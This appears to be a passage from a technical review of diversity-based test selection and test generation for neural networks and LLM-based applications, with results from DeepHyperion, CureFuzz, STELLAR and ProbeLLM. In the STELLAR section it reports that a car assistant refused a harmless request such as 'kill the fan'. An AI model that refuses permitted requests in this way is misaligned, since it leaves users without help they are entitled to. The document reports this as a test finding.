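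Diverse sets and random sets both work well for estimating accuracy. In the 22 classification settings, the estimates were off by an average of 2.19 percentage points for sets with high geometric diversity, 1.97 for random sets, 36 for DeepGini and 73 for distance-based surprise. Zhang and colleagues recommend diverse inputs for estimating accuracy and count random choice among the methods that encourage diversity, but the figures support simply choosing at random. For a network with 90% accuracy, the expected average error with 125 random labels is about 2.1 points, close to the 1.97 observed.

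Li, Cao and colleagues halved the number of labels by matching the distribution of the network's internal activity, so beating random choice is possible in principle. In the 2026 comparison, however, their method did worse than random choice, with an average error of 3.3 points in classification. Three other methods designed to estimate accuracy also did worse.

Diversity has a small advantage for retraining. In the 22 classification settings, retraining on inputs with high geometric diversity raised accuracy by 4.31 percentage points on average, compared with 3.59 for DeepGini. Over all 30 settings, the average gain from geometric diversity was 4.18 points, compared with 4.04 for random inputs. The standard-deviation score ranked last at a budget of 50 and first at 200, with its average gain rising from 0.89 to 4.76 points. Larger diverse sets probably represent the whole pool better.

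The inputs that reveal the most errors can be the worst for retraining. When the researchers retrained a malware detector on only the newly chosen apps, its accuracy fell by 27.9 points with apps picked by the surprise score, all of which the detector had misclassified. Accuracy rose by 0.76 points with random or geometrically diverse apps. Most of the large gains from retraining occurred where the pool contained adversarial examples. On networks already well suited to their data, all the methods produced small gains or losses.

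The *DeepGD* study also found that combining diversity with uncertainty helps retraining. The researchers trained each network further on 300 selected images and tested it on altered copies of the test images, such as rotated or blurred ones. DeepGD achieved 38% of the largest possible improvement, compared with 30% to 32% for three other methods based on the network's output probabilities.

### Computing cost and labelling cost

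Selection time rarely matters for small pools. To choose 200 inputs from a pool of digits, DeepGini took about 3.5 seconds, geometric diversity 14 seconds and distance-based surprise 139 seconds. A person who needs ten seconds per image would take 33 minutes to label them. Even the slowest method is worth the computing time, because in 139 seconds that person could label only 14 more random images, which would reveal 0.2 errors on average in the accurate LeNet-5.

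Whether DeepGD is worth using depends more on who does the labelling. DeepGD took 200 to 850 seconds to select images from the smaller collections, while the uncertainty scores took about five seconds. At a budget of 500 images, it found 1.8 percentage points more of the faults than the best uncertainty score. A tester using that score gains about 14 points by labelling 500 images instead of 300, so DeepGD's advantage is equivalent to labelling roughly 25 more images. That saves four minutes of work at ten seconds per image, or about two hours if a specialist needs five minutes for each.

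For large pools, choosing the inputs can take longer than labelling them. DeepGD took 65 hours to choose about 7,000 images from ImageNet, even with the search cut to 10 rounds. The researchers estimated that the full search would take more than 80 days. Labelling the chosen images at ten seconds each would take 19 hours. The concept-based method made its choice in 154 seconds, after a one-time preparation of about 65 minutes. *MetaSel* left Adaptive Test Selection out of its comparison because it had taken 80 times as long as distance-based surprise on Cifar-100, so the results don't show how a diversity-based method would have done.

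All these experiments fix the labelling budget in advance, but a tester who labels inputs one at a time can stop when new faults become rare. *AdaStop* (2026) adapts stopping rules from document screening, where reviewers track how often they still find a relevant document. It weighs the cost of each further label against the faults that label is likely to reveal.

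## Does seeking variety help when test inputs are generated, including prompts?

A tester who picks inputs from a fixed pool can find only the failures in that pool. The accurate LeNet-5 misclassifies 132 of its 10,000 test digits, so no selection method can find more than 132 errors. A tester can also create new inputs, for instance by altering a digit slightly, running the network on it, and altering it again if the network's confidence in the right answer has dropped.

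Diversity matters much more in a guided search than when picking images from a pool to test an accurate network. The search builds on its own earlier results, so a large share of its tests may soon fail, and once it has found one weakness it can produce hundreds of similar failures. Among the images picked from a pool, failures are so rare that few of them repeat each other.

A program that generates images unlike all earlier ones may also drift towards images that show nothing recognisable, whereas a tester who picks from a pool of photographs always gets a real photograph. Nobody has labelled the generated images, either.

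### Filling a map of digits and roads

Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, organise the search around a map. Each axis is a feature that a person can recognise, such as how bold a digit is or how broken its lines are, and each cell of the map holds one input. For handwritten digits, the tool works as follows:

1. Convert 900 test images of the digit 5 into curves, and place the 800 most varied ones on the map.
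2. Pick a filled cell at random, and slightly shift the points that define its digit's curves.
3. Shift them again if a point has left the image or the picture has not changed.
4. Run the network, and subtract the highest probability for any wrong digit from the probability for 5. The result is negative if the network misreads the image.
5. Find the cell that matches the new image's features. Keep the image if the cell is empty or if its result is lower than that of the image already there.
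6. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

Each new image replaces only images with similar features, so a thin digit that the network misclassifies cannot replace a bold one that it almost misclassifies.

The network under test classified 99.8% of the MNIST test digits correctly, leaving about 20 errors. In one hour, the tool produced between 1,163 and 7,292 misread digits on average, depending on which two features formed the map. These digits filled more than 100 cells on each map, and no map had more than 625 cells. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to images, found 111 misread digits. DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs that the network treats differently, found 43.

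The researchers also tested a simulated self-driving car by changing the shape of the road. Each road had to fit inside a fixed square and could not cross itself. In ten hours, the tool found 140 to 213 failures on average, in about 11 to 53 cells, while DeepJanus found five.

These comparisons don't show how much the map contributed. DeepJanus also rewards distance between inputs, and it aims for boundary pairs rather than many failures. The count of cells also favours DeepHyperion, which spreads its inputs over the same features. The map is still useful because DeepHyperion records how many inputs it tried in each cell and how many failed. A tester can therefore see that thin digits leaning to the left nearly always fail, which clusters made only of failures can't show.

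One kind of failure on the map may not be a mistake, because a person might read the image the same way. The network often misread bold 5s whose lines had closed into a loop, which Zohdinasab and colleagues say can pass for a 6 or a 9.

### When a 5 becomes a 6

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Ordinary programs can reject bad inputs, but a network that sorts pictures of animals will name an animal even when given a picture of a car.

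They ran five generators on networks that read handwritten digits, read house numbers or recognise objects in photographs. Each generator started from images of a single class, either the digit 5 or pizza, and altered them until the network changed its answer. Two people then judged each image, 220 people in all. The table gives the share of images that they found valid, and the share of those valid images that still showed a 5:

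| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten: valid | Still a 5 | House numbers: valid | Still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness and patches | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by faint noise | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepJanus | The digit's curves | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| Sinvad | Latent numbers | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |

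A generative model turns a short list of numbers, a point in its latent space, into an image. Sinvad creates test images by changing one of these numbers at a time. Its images of house numbers looked convincing, but most had become other digits, so only about 8% of its apparent failures were real.

Seeking variety can make this problem worse. A search that rewards both variety and wrong answers can count a 5 that has turned into a 6 as a success, because the image differs from all the earlier 5s and the network no longer classifies it as a 5. DLFuzz, which makes small pixel changes, mostly avoided the problem on handwritten digits, but such changes keep a search close to its starting images. The problem also depends on the data. On photographs, all the generators that Riccio and Tonella could apply kept the label on at least 83% of valid images, though each made only 20 images.

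An automatic filter can spare people some of this checking. One kind uses a network, trained on the same data as the network under test, to compress an image and rebuild it. The filter rejects the image if the rebuilt version differs greatly from the original. Two such filters accepted 84% of the generated images and matched human judgments 78% of the time. They accepted every generated photograph, including some that people could not recognise, but rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, most of which people could read. Rejecting readable images is a serious mistake for a tester who wants variety, because images unlike the training data may be the unusual inputs the tester is looking for.

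*CIT4DNN*, by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, seeks variety within the latent space itself by applying combinatorial interaction testing to the latent numbers. If a model has ten latent numbers and we split the range of each into three parts, there are 59,049 combinations of parts, but a couple of dozen images can cover every combination for any two numbers. The method can also restrict itself to regions of the latent space where inputs are rare. The paper reports that the method produced more varied test sets than earlier methods and was better at finding rare inputs that fail. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), which proposes a competing method, argues that rare inputs may not expose any weakness, since the network may handle an unusual-looking digit perfectly well.

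### Rewarding unfamiliar situations

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests systems that make a series of decisions, such as steering a car through simulated traffic. Here a test is a starting situation, and it fails if the run ends in a crash.

A run can pass through hundreds of states, so comparing each run with all the earlier ones would take a long time. The tool CureFuzz instead uses two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the tool trains the other to reproduce the first one's output on every state that comes up. The second network's error becomes small for familiar kinds of state and stays large for unfamiliar ones, so its average error over a run measures how new the run is. The time this takes does not grow with the number of earlier runs.

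CureFuzz then chooses which situations to alter by combining three numbers: how new the run was, how badly the system performed, and how much a tiny change at the start affected the end. It discards altered situations that break the rules of the simulation or begin with a collision. The researchers compared it with two other tools in 12-hour runs. To count kinds of crash, they split each dimension of the state space into ten parts and counted the cells that contained a crash:

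| System | MDPFuzz: crashes (kinds) | G-Model: crashes (kinds) | CureFuzz: crashes (kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car trained by trial and error | 120 (18) | 158 (12) | 295 (30) |
| Car trained on demonstrations | 86 (14) | 113 (13) | 181 (28) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 (9) | 138 (6) | 268 (14) |
| Cooperating players in a game | 52 (52) | 185 (156) | 85 (85) |

On both cars, G-Model found more crashes than MDPFuzz but fewer kinds, so finding more failures does not always mean finding more kinds of failure. The number of kinds also depends on cell size. CureFuzz's 295 crashes filled 10 cells when the researchers split each dimension into 5 parts, and 89 when they split it into 100.

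In the game, G-Model did much better than CureFuzz although it explored only about a third as much of the state space. Its crashes were mostly along the edge of the playing area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. When failures are concentrated in one place, a search that keeps moving to new areas will miss many of them. MDPFuzz also uses a measure of novelty, so the table compares ways of seeking variety and does not show how a search without it would do.

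### Choosing varied prompts

Software built on a language model usually sends the model a prompt template, a set of fixed instructions with gaps for the user's text. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, treat the template as the program under test and the text in the gaps as its input. They tested 46 templates from two public collections on the older OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The tasks included arithmetic, logical deduction and sorting news stories, and each came with inputs and correct answers, so a program could check the results.

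Their method applies adaptive random testing to a pool of existing inputs, so a candidate's score is its distance to the nearest earlier test. The researchers tried three distances:

- Normalised compression distance, the pairwise version of test set diameter.
- The angle between counts of neighbouring pairs, such as pairs of characters, in the two texts.
- The angle between two sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a network trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.

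They also tried a version that compares candidates only with earlier tests that passed. Suppose a candidate is 0.1 away from a failed test and 0.6 away from the nearest passed test. The usual score is 0.1, but the new score is 0.6, so the method is more likely to run the candidate and may find a second, similar failure. This raises the chance that a test fails but allows more similar failures, so it gives up some of the usual purpose of diversity. Yoon and colleagues argue that nobody can point to the exact fault in a prompt, and that several similar failures help a developer see a pattern. In one task, for example, the model classified companies as buildings when the text mentioned their locations.

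They scored each order by its APFD, on a scale from 0 to 100, but counted failures instead of faults, so every wrong answer counts even if it repeats an earlier one. Random order scores about 50. Compression distance raised the average over the 46 templates by about 3.6 points, so in a pool of 100 inputs the average failure appears fewer than four tests sooner. Test set diameter did about as well, and the other two distances brought no statistically significant improvement. Comparing candidates only with passed tests improved the results for compression distance on 32 templates, but only by about 1% on average.

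These small averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Compression distance | Sentence embeddings | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 82.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Completing a sequence of brackets | 71.3 | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Counting objects | 60.3 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Sorting descriptions into categories | 51.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 35.6 | 45.5 | 49.9 |

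On the directions task, a failing input came 18th on average in a pool of 100, instead of 52nd. But compression distance did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 templates, and a tester cannot know beforehand which tasks it will work well on.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that sentence embeddings represent inputs such as strings of brackets poorly. Input length may also matter, because test set diameter favours long inputs and the researchers did not control for length. A longer list of directions or objects is probably harder for the model, so selecting long inputs would find failures sooner on those tasks even if variety had no effect.

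### What makes two texts different?

Two prompts can differ in wording, in meaning or in what the model has to do. "Turn on the fog lights" and "Turn off the fog lights" have nearly the same wording and the same topic, but they require opposite actions. "Find me an Italian restaurant" and "I could murder a carbonara" share almost no words but call for the same search. Compression distance and character pairs measure wording, while sentence embeddings mostly measure topic. That would explain why embeddings did well at sorting descriptions into categories and badly at counting objects, where all the inputs have the same topic and the difficulty is in the counting.

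None of these distances measures which part of the task the model will get wrong. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by an embedding of the question together with a description of the error, because embeddings of the questions alone tend to group them by topic. This helps to count kinds of failure, but a tester can describe the error only after running the prompt.

Testers can also describe prompts by features that a person has chosen. They can then vary a request's politeness, slang, spelling mistakes and what it asks for, just as boldness and slant vary across a map of digits.

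### Guiding the search towards failures and away from old ones

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, use such features to generate prompts. They ran more than a million tests in three case studies:

- Safety: whether a language model gives harmful answers to malicious questions.
- Navigation: whether a car's assistant recommends places that fit a request. The researchers tested an open-source system and one from BMW.
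- Car control: whether an assistant correctly operates functions such as windows, lights and heating. This case also had an open-source system and one from BMW.

They paired these five systems with eight language models in 18 configurations and ran each method for two hours, usually six times per configuration.

The basic method, STELLAR, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with random combinations of features, such as "bar", "Italian", "rated 4" and "polite". A language model turns each combination into a request, the system answers, and the answer gets a fitness score. STELLAR then recombines and alters the combinations that led to the worst answers. It also removes requests that are too similar to others.

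The diversified versions add an archive of earlier failures and score a new request higher the further its sentence embedding is from the nearest one in the archive. They also replace the weakest requests with new ones in every round. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random, while STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each replacement and picks the one furthest from the archive, much as adaptive random testing does.

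To count kinds of failure, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Pool the failures that all the methods found.
2. Turn each failing request and its answer into an embedding, and cluster the embeddings. Use the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score.
3. Find the method with the fewest failures in a configuration, and draw that many failures at random from each method.
4. Calculate the share of clusters that each sample touches.
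5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twenty times and take the average.

The results for four of the systems, averaged over their language models, were:

| System | Failures: STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random | Clusters touched: STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
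| Car control, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

On these systems, undiversified search found 1.6 to 3.6 times as many failures as random search. Diversified search found 25% to 45% fewer failures than undiversified search, but they covered more clusters. On BMW's car-control system, diversified search found about as many failures as random search, and every method covered 95% or 96% of the clusters. Averaged over all five systems, STELLAR covered 72% of the clusters, STELLAR-D covered 77%, and STELLAR-DS and random search each covered 78%.

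So random requests, with no archive or distance calculations, produced failures as varied as those from the best diversified search. The diversity steps mostly undid the narrowing that guidance had caused. Diversified search still had an advantage over random search because it found more failures, though fewer than guided search without the diversity steps.

Taking equal samples in step 3 makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because a method that finds more failures will usually touch more clusters. But a tester wants to know how many kinds of failure each method finds in a fixed time, say two hours, and sampling discards the extra failures that undiversified search finds in that time. Suppose there are 40 kinds of failure, 10 common and 30 rare. Undiversified search finds 200 failures, a tenth of them rare, and diversified search finds 120, a fifth of them rare. In samples of 80 failures,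 undiversified search covers 17 kinds on average and diversified search covers 22. When all their failures are counted, they cover 25 and 27. A random search that finds only 80 failures, as varied as those from diversified search, covers 22 kinds either way. The published results therefore support diversified search over random search more clearly than over undiversified search.

There can also be more clusters than causes. For BMW's car-control system running on GPT-5, a BMW specialist reviewed 20 tests from each cluster, found the failures realistic, and recommended merging related clusters, which left six types. The most common was ignoring part of a request. Another was refusing a harmless request, such as "kill the fan". That failure would be hard for ordinary testing tools to predict from the distance between requests, because a single word caused it.

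### Do models that fail more have more kinds of failure?

Huang, Jiang and colleagues' tool, ProbeLLM, also generates questions. It starts from questions in five public benchmarks and uses a language model to write new ones that have checkable answers. At each step, a search procedure chooses whether to generate a question on a topic unlike those covered so far or a variation on an earlier question. The tool ran 500 steps on each of 12 language models and then clustered the failures.

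Across the 12 models, the number of clusters rose with the average error rate (ordinary correlation 0.864). The researchers conclude that models with higher error rates tend to fail in more varied ways, and that the number of clusters is a meaningful sign of that variety.

The result compares models rather than test sets, so it does not show that varied tests find more kinds of failure. Every model received the same number of questions. A model that fails more often gives the clustering algorithm more points, and the algorithm will usually form more clusters from them. DeepSeek-V3.2 got about 209 questions wrong and had 10 clusters, while Llama-3.1-8B got about 400 wrong and had 19. Both had about one cluster for every 21 failures, so the extra failures are enough to explain the extra clusters. For the five models with published figures, the algorithm also did not place 32% to 51% of the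 failures in any cluster.

The same work compared how varied the failures were. For Llama-3.1-8B, 241 clustered failures from the existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters, while 239 from ProbeLLM's questions formed 19. Questions in one benchmark often share a format, which may group their failures into a few large clusters. Part of the difference may also come from other changes ProbeLLM makes, such as using web search and running code to write harder questions. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the share of steps spent on new topics and the error rate, though they did not compare that share with the number of clusters.

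### Answers that vary and judges that err

An ordinary program usually gives the same output each time it receives the same input, so repeating a test reveals nothing. A language model may answer correctly once and wrongly the next time. If it fails on a prompt 40% of the time, two runs have a 64% chance of revealing a failure, compared with 40% for one run. Repeating a prompt can therefore help find failures even though it adds no variety, and a single pass is weaker evidence about similar inputs than it is for an ordinary program.

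Yoon and colleagues ran each input several times and counted it as passed if at least half of the answers were correct. This takes many runs and removes only part of the noise. An input that the model gets right 60% of the time should pass under this rule, but with five runs it has a 32% chance of counting as a failure. With 100 runs, a tester could try 100 different inputs once each rather than 20 inputs five times each.

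Checking the answers adds a second source of error. Sorokin and colleagues compared several models with human labels and chose GPT-4o-mini to judge answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that were bad with the share of bad answers that it flagged, was 0.79 for safety, 0.71 for navigation and 0.96 for car control. If the two shares are equal, about one in five answers flagged as unsafe is safe. A search for the worst-rated answers will tend to collect the judge's mistakes along with the system's, and a reward for variety can spread those mistakes over many clusters. Ten BMW staff who rated navigation answers agreed well on whether an answer addressed the request, but only moderately on whether it was too wordy.

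In a trial of the model that writes the requests, reviewers judged 93.5% of the navigation requests and 96% of the car-control requests valid. Generated requests can still be ambiguous. One car-control request read "Turn the headlights and the reading light in front left and rear left", without saying on or off. The expected result was that the lights would come on, so the test counted as a failure when they stayed off. The specialist accepted this as a realistic failure because drivers do leave words out, but a person might have asked what the driver meant.

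Comparing the car's final state with the requested one avoids the judge for part of the test, though the request must still be clear. ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer, which excludes open-ended requests, where correct answers can differ widely. In a human check of a sample, 93.6% of its questions were answerable, 96.4% were unambiguous, and its judge made no mistakes.
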